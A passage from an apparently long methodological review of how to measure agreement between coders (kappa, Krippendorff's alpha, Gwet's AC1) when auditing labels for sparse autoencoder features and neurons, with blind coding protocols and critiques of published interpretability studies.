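| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The coders are equally accurate in every row, but someone who saw only the kappa of 0.14 might wrongly conclude that they had been careless. When only 1% of the texts match, most of the coders' yes codes are false alarms, but a reader who saw only the AC1 of 0.89 probably wouldn't guess this. A kappa from a sample with equal numbers of matching and non-matching texts is also weak evidence of how the coders would do on ordinary text.

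### The dispute over AC1

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that complaints about kappa and alpha have increased since 2013.

In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet thinks pi and kappa are flawed because they treat every rating as a possible guess. A rater who is sure of an answer isn't guessing, so only an unknown portion of the ratings can produce chance agreement. A guess is equally likely to be yes or no, so when at least one rater guesses, the two agree half the time.

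It remains to estimate how often this happens. Gwet uses the spread of the ratings, 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when yes and no are equally common and close to 0 when nearly all ratings are the same. Half of this is the chance agreement in AC1:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{2} \times 4p(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$$

For the skewed example, chance agreement in AC1 is 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.219, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.219)/(1 − 0.219), or about 0.74. With two categories, the chance agreement values in AC1 and Scott's pi always add up to 1. Both are 0.5 when the answers are evenly split. As one answer becomes more common, chance agreement rises towards 1 in pi and falls towards 0 in AC1.

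Gwet tested the coefficients in a simulation where 95% of the items had the trait and each rater guessed on 5% of the items. Kappa was on average 32% to 39% below what Gwet defined as the true reliability, depending on the sample size, while AC1 was within 1% of it. But when the simulated raters guessed, they chose between the two categories with equal probability, as AC1 assumes.

A bored coder who has noticed that nearly every label is adequate would more plausibly keep answering yes. Suppose two coders, without reading the labels, each say yes to a random 95% of them. Artstein and Poesio calculate that such coders would agree on 90.5% of the items. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.90, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. AC1 also shares a weakness with S. Its general formula divides by the number of categories minus one, so adding an unused third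 category to the skewed example would raise AC1 from 0.74 to 0.78.

Krippendorff disputes that there is a paradox. When codes hardly vary, they provide little information about whether the coders can tell the categories apart, so high agreement can't demonstrate reliability. Artstein and Poesio agree that the low coefficients are justified, since coders who assign the common category indiscriminately will also agree often and usually be right. The test is whether they agree on the rare category, and in Gwet's example the two raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait.

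In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on harms from AI, one annotator gave every item the same code on some tasks, and kappa was 0.000. The formula gives this result because, if coder A always says yes, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal coder B's share of yes codes. The paper attributes the low kappas to prevalence and concludes from AC1 and raw agreement that reliability was strong. But an annotator who never used the other code has not shown that they can recognise the cases it was meant for.

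Krippendorff's argument is stronger when people will use the codes to tell items apart, as they do in most checks on feature labels, including filtering out bad labels and finding the few features that concern deception. Gwet is right that a low kappa on skewed data doesn't prove that the coders were careless, and AC1 is reasonable if their guesses really are like coin tosses. Someone who only wants to know how often a second coder would give the same answer can use raw agreement, which requires no assumptions about guessing. If the rare category matters, researchers should look for more examples of it, perhaps among labels with low automatic scores, and report how they chose the sample, because the coefficient will apply to that mixture.

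### Two cases from 2026

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, and each coded 100 texts per study. In four studies, fewer than 14% of the codes were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though raw agreement was above 85%. Raw agreement was 87% for climate security and 72% for gun control, but the alphas were almost the same, at 0.43 and 0.41.

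Skew may not be the only reason for the low alphas. Nakamura and colleagues also mention the coders' lack of training or a practice round as a possible cause. They add that with 100 texts, changing a single code can shift alpha sharply when positives are rare. The same is true of kappa. If two coders both say yes to three of the 100 texts and each says yes to three others alone, kappa is 0.47. If one coder changes one answer so that both say yes to a fourth text, kappa rises to 0.59.

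Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, asked 46 annotators to judge documents returned by search systems. One question was whether a document fully resolved the query with nothing important left to add, and only 11.8% of the answers were yes. Kappa for these answers was 0.411, while AC1 was 0.846. Either coefficient implies a raw agreement of about 88%, and implies that when one annotator said yes, another did so only about 48% of the time. The yes answers would therefore be poor support for a list of complete documents, although the annotators agreed on most of the incomplete ones.

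### What to report

*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends always reporting kappa alongside raw agreement and a measure such as AC1. A better minimum for feature labels is one chance-corrected coefficient with its confidence interval, raw agreement, and the share of items each coder put in each category. Readers can calculate kappa, pi and AC1 from the last two, whichever coefficient the researchers reported.

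The shares can also reveal problems that a high coefficient does not show. On one question in *AStockArena*, two annotators agreed on 94.4% of 1,293 items, with an AC1 of 0.938 after the researchers reduced the answers to pass or gap. Kappa was 0.483. One annotator used "partially coherent" 15 times and the other 77 times, so they understood that category differently.

Category shares also provide a baseline for raw agreement. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judgements about which of two responses was more manipulative. The human majority matched the model on 84% of the questions without a tie. The category shares alone would have produced 77% agreement, so the result was only seven percentage points above that baseline.

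For the skewed example, a complete report would include the coders' 80% agreement on 200 features, with a 95% interval from 74% to 86%, and the 87.5% of labels that each accepted. Kappa was 0.09, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.25 by Gwet's large-sample formula. Cohen's simpler standard error would give a wider interval, −0.17 to 0.34, because it ignores the sampling error in chance agreement. The report should also include how many labels the coders rejected, 25 each with only five in common, because rejected labels are the ones someone would want to fix.

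## Blind multi-coder protocols adapted to feature labels

Content analysts produce reliability data in a fixed order. They decide what counts as an item, write the codebook, train the coders on practice material and have them code new material independently. Then they compute agreement, settle the differences and archive the records. To adapt this procedure to feature labels, researchers have to hide more information from the coders than they would in a newspaper study and convert free-text labels into a form that lets them compute an agreement coefficient.

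### Items, codebook and training

In interview research, coders often disagree because they attached their codes to different stretches of text. *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research* (Lakens, 2026) quotes a warning from Campbell and colleagues (2013) that this can "wreak havoc" with attempts to measure agreement. For feature labels, each item to be coded is a unit plus a set of activating examples, all cut to the same length and with the same tokens marked. Giving every coder the same set prevents sampling differences from affecting the result. The sample of units matters too, because 50 features that someone picked for a figure are probably clearer than most.

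A codebook gives coders a shared standard, especially for how much detail to include. Lakens describes a 1997 study in which six researchers analysed the same focus-group transcript. They largely agreed on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently. Lakens thinks they differed mostly in how much detail they gave, which better instructions could fix. For feature labels, such an instruction might be to name the narrowest concept that covers at least 16 of the 20 examples. The codebook also needs separate codes for examples with no visible pattern and examples with several unrelated patterns.

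In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note on software for coding texts, Krippendorff wants researchers to write the instructions without reference to the texts that coders will receive, so that they don't write the answers for one particular sample into the rules. Coders may think of new codes as they work, but these count only as suggestions for the next version of the instructions.

A pilot shows where the codebook is ambiguous. In *Examining Chinese Users’ Feedback Comments on HIV Self-testing Kits From e-Commerce Platforms*, three coders practised on 50 comments and then coded another 50 independently. The researchers calculated agreement, discussed the discrepancies with the coders and revised the codebook. After three rounds of this, alpha was between 0.79 and 1.00 for the nine categories. Each coder then coded a separate set of about 600 comments.

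New comments prevent coders from relying on their memory of the agreed answers. But a team that repeats the test until alpha is high enough will sometimes stop at a round where it was high by chance, so the last pilot is a poor source for the published figure. *Media portrayals of assisted suicide before, during, and after legalization changes*, a study of Austrian newspapers, used a separate test after training, in which two of the researchers independently coded 43 new items drawn at random. Alpha was above 0.80 in every category. However, both coders had co-written the study, and an outsider with only the codebook might have agreed with them less.

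*Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* similarly warns that reporting coefficients "risks creating the illusion of rigor" when they show only whether the team that wrote a codebook can apply it. Krippendorff adds that thorough but undocumented training inflates agreement, because it gives coders a shared understanding that nobody else can get from the instructions. An audit of feature labels should therefore use at least some coders who had no part in writing the codebook, and train them only with publishable material.

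When a language model does the coding, its prompt is the codebook, and each rewrite after seeing the results amounts to another pilot round. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) warns that annotation has become so cheap that researchers could try many prompts until one gives the result they want. Freezing the prompt before drawing the final sample would prevent this.

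### What the coders must not know

Coders must not see each other's codes, because copied answers would count as agreement. Krippendorff also rules out any communication about the task. A model used as a coder needs a fresh session for each item, because its earlier answers may otherwise influence later ones.

Coders also must not see the automatic label. People tend to anchor on a machine's suggestion, so two coders who have read the label "plural nouns" may agree because they are looking for the same thing. If the coder is a model, hiding the label means blocking web access, because Neuronpedia publishes labels for many features. Some published labels may also be in the model's training data, which is harder to rule out. Using units from a newly trained SAE is one precaution.

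The automatic score also hints at whether there is a pattern to find, so a coder who sees a low score may give up too easily.

Coders should not know whether an item is an SAE feature, a neuron or a random control, because someone who expects features to be cleaner than neurons may try harder to find a pattern in a feature. A random control is a set of randomly drawn snippets with randomly marked tokens, so the marks don't correspond to anything in the network. The display can also reveal an item's type. For instance, neurons often fire on more of the text than SAE features do, so every item should have about the same number of marked tokens. Each item also needs a random code name and a random place in the order.

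Coders who judge an existing label have to see it, but they can still be blind to its score, to whether a person or a model wrote it, and to whether it belongs to the unit.

Content analysts also try to keep coders from knowing the hypothesis, and sometimes from knowing that their reliability is being tested. In *Gender-Role Portrayals in Television Advertising Across the Globe*, 29 of the 30 coders were students who did not know the hypotheses. The other was one of the authors, who presumably did. The researchers ran three reliability tests, one of them on finished work without telling the coders. About 65% of the reliability measures across the three tests were above 0.80. An unannounced test guards against coders taking more care when they know that someone will check. Researchers in a labelling study could run a similar check by secretly including some items twice under different code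 names, to see whether each coder gives the same answer both times.

### Agreement first, discussion afterwards

Researchers should compute agreement from the codes that coders first submitted. In Campbell and colleagues' interview study, coders agreed 54% of the time even with a detailed codebook. Discussion then resolved 91% of the disagreements, raising agreement to 96%. The 96% shows that the team could reach a consensus, but another team using the same codebook should expect agreement closer to 54%. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, use "agreement" when coders reconcile their differences through discussion and "reliability" when they apply codes independently.

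Researchers should also record the minimum acceptable coefficient before computing agreement, though it can differ between codes. *Examining influencer compliance with advertising regulations in branded vaping content on Instagram* required an alpha above 0.8 because its coders looked for concrete features, such as a warning label. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, required a kappa of 0.90 for its 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for 220 narrower ones, on the grounds that insisting on very high reliability can reduce validity. Feature labels could likewise have a higher minimum for a broad category such as "concerns deception" than for the exact wording.

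Someone then has to choose a final label for each disputed unit. If the coders settle it in conversation, the most senior person may win regardless of the evidence. It is safer to have an adjudicator who did none of the coding follow a written rule and give a reason for each decision. The adjudicator should be allowed to accept both labels, since both may be correct for a polysemantic unit. Adjudication never changes the reliability coefficient, which is calculated from the original codes, and those codes stay in the archive.

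### Four ways to make labels comparable

Camuffo and colleagues distinguish single-category outputs from outputs in which the text itself is the result, and warn that extracting scores from open text adds another source of error. Feature labels are open text, and kappa counts two labels as a match only if they are identical, so "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" would be a disagreement. Researchers can avoid this problem in at least four ways.

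| Task | Item | Coefficient | What chance means | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a given label | a unit with its label | ordinal alpha, or nominal for yes or no | ratings in the usual proportions, whatever the label | a different label might fit just as well |
| Assign the unit to a category | a unit | nominal alpha | categories in the usual proportions, whatever the unit | differences within a category |
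| Write labels for a third party to match | a unit with two new labels | matching coefficient (below) | matches between labels of different units | the matcher's idea of "same" |
| Apply a label to unseen texts | a text, for a given label | nominal alpha for each label | yes and no in the usual proportions, whatever the text | a clear label can be false |

Rating a given label takes the least work of these tasks. Its main weakness in practice is that coders may approve nearly every label, which makes alpha low and uninformative. Researchers can add decoys, which are labels that belong to other units, to check that the coders are paying attention, but they should leave the decoys out of the coefficient. In the earlier example with 87.5% approval, kappa was 0.09. Adding 50 obvious decoys to the 200 real labels would raise kappa to 0.62 if both coders rejected every decoy, even though their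 agreement on the real labels would be unchanged.

Category codes are useful for counting or finding features that concern a topic such as deception. But two coders can disagree completely about what a feature does and still choose the same category. One might describe a feature as "lies told to the police" and the other as "conjuring tricks", and both would code it as deception.

In the matching task, two coders each write a label from the examples alone. A matcher, who knows nothing about the units, then sees pairs of labels and decides whether both describe the same concept. Some pairs come from the same unit and others from two different units, in random order. Let m_s be the share of same-unit pairs that the matcher accepts and m_d the share of different-unit pairs. The coefficient has the same form as kappa:

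$$\frac{m_s - m_d}{1 - m_d}$$

If the matcher accepts 60% of same-unit pairs and 5% of different-unit pairs, the coefficient is 0.58. Vaguer labels, such as "words in sentences", might raise the same-unit rate to 70%, but they would also match the labels of other units. If the different-unit rate rose to 40%, the coefficient would drop to 0.50. Apart from small-sample details, this coefficient is alpha with a distance of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Its value depends on which units supply the different-unit pairs, because labels from 200 features about deception will match by chance far more often than labels from 200 random features. It also depends on how strict the matcher is, so a second matcher should judge the same pairs and the researchers should report how well the two agree.

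Several coders separately apply a label to unseen texts, the same task a scorer performs in a detection test. Their agreement measures how clear the label is, and comparing their answers with the unit's activations measures how well the label predicts firing. Coders could agree almost perfectly on which snippets contain plural nouns even if the unit fires on something else, so high agreement doesn't show that the label predicts firing. Such a study needs many labels as well as many texts, because 1,000 snippets for one label provide evidence about only that label.

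Matching suits an audit of published labels best because it is the only one of the four tasks in which people write new labels without seeing the old ones. When an important conclusion depends on a particular label, applying that label to new texts is a more useful check.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a laboratory has published labels for a million SAE features, and an auditor wants to know how much the wording depends on the explainer. The numbers in this example are invented.

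The auditor draws 340 features at random, sets 40 aside for two pilot rounds, and adds 50 neurons and 50 random controls to the remaining 300, making 400 items with 20 snippets each. Three coders who had no part in writing the codebook give every item a label of at most 12 words, or the code "no pattern". At four minutes per item, this takes each coder about 27 hours. Krippendorff cautions that two coders may not be enough, because the coders should reflect the range of people who will have to understand the results. Coders don't all have to code every item, at least when the coefficient is alpha. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, the five observers supplied only 159 of the 200 possible judgements.

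The three new labels for each feature form three pairs, or 900 pairs across all features. The auditor mixes these with 900 pairs of new labels from different features. Another 900 pairs combine the published label with each coder's label for the same feature, and the last 900 combine it with labels for other features. Two matchers each judge all 3,600 pairs, which takes about 10 hours per matcher at 10 seconds a pair. A pair counts as a match only if both matchers accept it.

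Suppose the matchers accept 540 of 900 same-feature pairs of new labels and 45 of 900 different-feature pairs. The coefficient is then 0.58, and a bootstrap that resamples whole features would give a 95% interval extending at most about 0.06 either side. The labels would fail if the auditor had set the minimum at 0.667. If the acceptance rates for the published labels are 50% for same-feature pairs and 5% for different-feature pairs, the coefficient is 0.47. The explainer's labels would then differ from the coders' labels somewhat more than the coders' labels differ from each other, so part of the unreliability would come from the explainer and part from the difficulty of the task.

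If three coders each labeled 50 controls made of random text and wrote a specific label in 45 of the 150 cases, they saw patterns that weren't there 30% of the time. Their labels for the real features probably include some imaginary patterns too.

### Records for an auditor

An auditor who was not present needs enough records to recompute the coefficient and to repeat the coding.

| Record | What it allows an auditor to check |
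|---|---|
| Full list of units, sampling rule and random seed | whether anyone replaced awkward units |
| Every item exactly as displayed | whether coders saw the same examples, and whether the display gave anything away |
| Dated versions of the codebook and prompts, with pilot results | whether the rules changed after the final sample was drawn |
| Dated minimum coefficient and exclusion rules | whether the standard changed after the results came in |
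| Coders' backgrounds and training, or model versions and settings | whether similar coders are still available |
| Raw codes by item and coder, from before any discussion | the coefficient, category shares and direction of disagreements |
| Key to the code names, with decoys and controls | whether coders noticed false labels and random text |
| All the matchers' decisions | how often labels of different units matched |
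| Final labels, with the adjudicator's reasons | which labels were in dispute |

The key should stay with someone who does no coding until all the codes are in.

### Two audits of interpretability papers

In 2026, two groups used protocols of this kind on the claims in interpretability papers. They did not code feature labels, but the same problems came up. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers which make causal claims about a network should state the assumptions behind them. Two people independently coded 30 papers with the same rubric and without seeing each other's codes. They answered four questions about each paper:

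| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Does it offer a performance metric in place of an assumption? | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

All the kappas and alphas are below 0.667. On the second question, kappa exceeds alpha, which happens when coders use the categories in different proportions. Neither coder gave any paper the top code, so they were choosing between partial disclosure and none. With 30 papers, the published figures are possible only if the same coder found partial disclosure in all 13 papers on which the two disagreed.

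Lin and Liu report that the coders disagreed over whether informal remarks about limitations count as disclosure. They argue that this supports their position, since clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. But an unclear codebook rule would produce the same disagreement, and a pilot round might have exposed the problem.

They adjudicated the disagreements on the fourth question twice, once in favour of the milder code and once in favour of the harsher one. The first rule gave 19 papers that offered a metric in place of an assumption, and the second gave 26. They published both counts, the raw responses, and the scripts for kappa and alpha.

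The coders agreed completely that none of the 30 papers has a section devoted to its assumptions, but they saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. An earlier audit of 10 papers provides better evidence, because its single coder also searched the main texts and found no such section.

In *Position*, a separate paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the strength of claims with the strength of the methods behind them. They used three levels: observing a correlation, intervening on the network, and showing what would have happened to the same input under a different intervention. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a level to each claim's method and to its wording. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims separately, each with the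 same codebook and worked examples.

The researchers had decided beforehand that alpha should be above 0.6. It was 0.66 for methods (95% interval 0.53 to 0.77), which met the threshold, and 0.56 for the wording of claims (0.48 to 0.62), which did not. Both intervals include 0.6, so another sample of papers could have reversed either result.

All seven models gave the same level to 70% of the methods but to only 34% of the claims. This disagreement greatly affected the main finding, since the share of claims worded more strongly than their methods allowed was 34% in DeepSeek V3's coding and 66% in Mistral Large's. The codebook may explain part of the disagreement, because it places the verb "encodes" at the highest level, while a checklist for researchers in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest.

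Joshi and colleagues call the agreement between models "a consistency check, not a validity guarantee", because the models probably learned from much of the same interpretability literature. All seven models also received claims that Opus 4.5 had already extracted, so nobody tested whether another coder would have picked out the same ones. The public files include the codebook, the code and every model's annotations, but not the full list of papers, so an outsider can recompute alpha more easily than repeat the coding.

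### Does agreement reward shallow labels?

Many qualitative researchers don't use reliability coefficients. McDonald and colleagues found them in about one in nine qualitative papers at two major conferences on human–computer interaction and collaborative work between 2016 and 2018. Some researchers avoid them on principle. Keene's *Spotlight on Qualitative Methods* quotes the methodologist Janice Morse as saying that a second coder "will keep the analysis superficial, obvious, insignificant and trite". Keene explains that simple codes are easier to apply consistently than nuanced ones. Researchers also become more sensitive to their material over time, so a newcomer with a codebook can't be expected to see everything they see.

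Coders would agree more often on the label "punctuation" than on "closing quotation marks at the end of a character's speech", even if the second described the feature much more accurately. A laboratory that chose its explainer by agreement alone could end up with reliable but uninformative labels.

Lakens defends reliability by citing O'Connor and Joffe's (2020) guide to agreement in qualitative research. They argue that if people working separately reach the same interpretation, the pattern is not just one researcher's invention, and readers who coded the material would probably find it too. Lakens also points to a 2025 study in which two teams independently analysed the same survey answers and found largely the same themes. He says researchers who reject reliability can easily tell whatever story they want.

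The reply is persuasive for feature labels because developers use them to search, filter and count features, so a wrong label does more harm than a wrong margin note on an interview transcript. Keene accepts that several coders are useful when the codes will become variables in a quantitative analysis, and McDonald and colleagues recommend measuring agreement when a team applies an existing codebook or reports numbers. The objection is stronger in exploratory work, where one researcher may spend weeks on a few units and revise the concepts along the way.

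Shallow labels are also easier to detect in a network than in an interview. A vague label matches the labels of other units, which lowers the matching coefficient, and it predicts firing on texts where the unit does not fire. Reporting a detection score next to the agreement figure would reveal many labels that are reliable only because they are broad.

Olah and Jermyn, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, make a different case for qualitative evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that the field is too young to rely on summary statistics. In a mature science, researchers know which few hypotheses to compare and can choose a statistic that distinguishes them, but interpretability researchers are still debating whether "feature" is the right concept. A precise measurement is little use if nobody knows whether it tracks the property of interest. On Olah and Jermyn's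 own team, summary statistics made a new way of training SAEs look promising, but when the researchers inspected the features, they found that the statistics were misleading.

Because alpha is a summary statistic, a value of 0.58 could come from coders who agree on most features and disagree on the rest, or from coders who partly agree on every feature. The only way to find out is to read the disagreements, which is a good reason to publish the labels along with the coefficient.

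Olah and Jermyn propose replacing statistical significance with what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need error bars to show that he had seen cells through a microscope. But Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and that striking structure sometimes comes from something other than what is being studied. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produce detailed pictures that mostly reflect the original image.

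Activating examples carry the same risk. A thoughtful reader can find a theme in almost any twenty snippets of text, so an apparent theme may have nothing to do with the network. Random controls measure how often coders find such themes, but only if the coders don't know which items are controls.

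## Studies in which people label or rate units

Researchers have published human ratings of hundreds of SAE features, but most studies gave each unit to only one person, so the ratings rarely show how well people agree. The main exceptions are a large 2022 collection of neuron descriptions, for which people wrote the labels themselves, and a September 2026 study of SAE features, in which people judged machine-written interpretations.

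### Three descriptions of each neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that learns from human-written labels how to label neurons in image networks. The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write those labels. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activating regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. Three people labelled each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, with no machine labels to copy.

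The researchers used BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are, to compare the descriptions. It uses a language model's numerical representations of words to pair each word in one text with the closest word in the other, then averages the similarities. Two differently worded descriptions with the same meaning would therefore score well.

| Network | Training images | Neurons | People with each other | MILAN with people |
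|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 | – |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 | – |
| DINO | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 | – |

The last column comes from tests in which MILAN had learned only from the other networks.

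The score of 0.25 measures how similar the descriptions are, not the share of neurons on which people agreed, and the researchers reported no chance-corrected coefficient. Raw BERTScores are usually much higher than this even for unrelated sentences, so the researchers probably used a common option that rescales the measure to put unrelated sentences near zero. The usual baseline for that option comes from ordinary web text, but descriptions of two different neurons, such as "red objects" and "rusty objects", resemble each other far more than two random sentences do. Measuring how much of the 0.25 depends on the neuron would require scoring descriptions of different neurons too, as in the matching task.

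MILAN's labels were closer to the human descriptions than the human descriptions were to each other. This doesn't show that MILAN describes neurons better than people do, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions tends to produce typical wording, and a typical description can be fairly close to all three human descriptions of a neuron even when those differ widely. Scoring each machine label against the closest of the three would also raise MILAN's agreement score. The researchers treat the comparison as a sanity check, not as evidence that MILAN is a reliable tool.

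The descriptions are more informative than the scores. For one neuron, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". They may all have seen the same pattern and described it at different levels of generality, or the third worker may have ignored the images without snakes. For another neuron, they wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", which are nearly identical. The instructions included a warning that the regions might show several different things, but no rule about how general a description should be. A codebook with such a rule might have raised agreement considerably.

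Workers received 8 cents per description, or about $4,900 for the whole collection, and each description took about 30 seconds. People with enough expertise to label features in language models cost more and need longer, which may be one reason later studies did not repeat the work this way.

### One judgement per unit

From 2023, researchers mainly used human ratings to test whether SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons, or whether one type of SAE produced clearer features than another. Rating each unit once is an efficient way to compare averages, because rating a new unit usually adds more information than rating the same unit again. But with only one rating per unit, researchers can't calculate agreement between raters.

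In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model, a single annotator, who was also an author, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features. The ranges covered weak as well as strong activations, which made a polysemantic neuron less likely to be mistaken for a monosemantic one. The score ran from 0 to 14 and combined the annotator's confidence in an interpretation, how well it fit the activating text and the unit's effect on the next word, and how specific it was. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Another rater would be unlikely to reverse so large a gap, but might well disagree about which features scored above 8, the level the researchers considered quite interpretable.

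Later studies looked for smaller differences. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested a design that determines whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether each feature was interpretable, and wrote an explanation if they could. Judging by these counts, only one person rated each feature.

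The researchers then paired each Gated feature with one from an ordinary SAE that the same person had rated, so a lenient rater would raise both scores. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to the others. Pairing removes the effect of leniency, but if raters were unsure where "maybe" ended and "yes" began, their inconsistent answers would still make a real difference harder to detect.

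Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used a similar procedure for JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature fires only above a learned threshold. They compared these with Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Five raters each judged whether one feature from each of 81 SAEs was mostly monosemantic, giving 405 ratings in total. All three designs received similar ratings.

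Reliability matters a great deal when a study finds no difference, because five people answering at random would also have rated the three designs alike. The raters presumably did much better than chance, but neither study measured by how much.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), two raters, both of them authors, "collectively inspected" 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs and recorded one joint verdict on each feature. They judged between 60% and 97% of the features in each SAE interpretable. The confidence intervals are wide (41% to 77% for the lowest figure), and they account only for the random sampling of features, not for the possibility that another pair of raters would apply a different standard. Kissane and colleagues set a high standard, requiring a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples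 and in weaker ones too, but they acknowledge that the method relies heavily on subjective judgement. They expected mistakes in both directions, including some polysemantic features judged interpretable.

For *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) recruited raters from outside the project through a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. The raters described each unit in words and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. The 30 features with the most influence on guessing people's professions from their biographies averaged 81.5. Marks and colleagues reported only averages, although raters may have used the 100-point scale differently. They note that a random sample of people would probably have varied more than these raters.

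Raters tended to label features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. If most raters make this mistake, they could agree closely on the wrong label.

| Study | Evidence shown | What the raters did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer study | examples from strong and weak activations, effects on the next word | whether a unit was a feature or a neuron |
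| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | activating examples, above all the strongest | the SAE, layer and part of the network (except that one group of Gemma features was rated separately) |
| *Jumping Ahead* | summary information, examples from the full range of activation | the SAE |
| Kissane and colleagues | 20 strongest examples, random weaker ones, effects on the next word, source tokens | not stated |
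| Marks and colleagues | strongest tokens, example texts, words most affected by removing the unit | not stated |

None of these five studies reported a chance-corrected coefficient, though a small overlap between raters would have been enough to calculate one. If the raters in *Jumping Ahead* had used 60 of their 405 ratings on features that a colleague had already rated, the comparison would still have covered 345 features. If the raters agreed on 80% of those 60 features, and 50% agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.20. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show whether agreement was close to chance.

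### The 2026 study of dual-end interpretation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured agreement much more fully in *From Input to Output*. They built an agent called DAFI that gives SAE features three kinds of interpretation. The input interpretation describes the text that activates a feature, the output interpretation describes the words that become more likely when someone amplifies it, and the functional interpretation connects the two. For example, one feature activates on text about tourism, and amplifying it promotes names such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Its functional interpretation is that it links tourism to particular destinations.

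A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the functional interpretations from 1 to 5. A score of 4 means that representative evidence from both ends supports a clear relation, and any score of 4 or more is a pass. To check these scores, two authors rated 40 features from the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The sample deliberately included features from different layers and with low, medium and high scores.

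The two annotators worked independently and saw neither the system's scores nor each other's answers. They rated how well the input and output interpretations fit and how plausible the functional interpretation was, each from 1 to 5. They also classified the relation between input and output as Equivalent (the same concept), Shift (different concepts with a meaningful link) or Break (no established link).

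| What was compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, between annotators | quadratic weighted kappa | 0.841 |
| | rank correlation | 0.865 |
| | ratings within one point | 92.5% |
| Pass or fail, between annotators | kappa | 0.826 |
| | raw agreement | 92.5% |
| Type of relation, between annotators | kappa | 0.576 |
| | raw agreement | 70.0% |
| Plausibility, each annotator with the system | rank correlation | 0.809 and 0.777 |
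| Pass or fail, each annotator with the system | raw agreement | 95.0% and 92.5% |

The annotators disagreed on pass or fail for only three features. The published figures imply that each annotator passed either about two thirds of the features or about one third, so prevalence is not a serious problem. But 40 features is a small sample. Cohen's approximate formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 1 for the kappa of 0.826, and a fourth disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.77.

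The choice of features probably raised the coefficients for plausibility. Most of DAFI's final interpretations scored exactly 4, so a random sample would have had fewer clear successes and failures, and the annotators would have agreed less on how to rank them. Including the whole range is a good way to test whether people can tell strong interpretations from weak ones, but the 0.841 describes this mixture of features and not DAFI's output as a whole.

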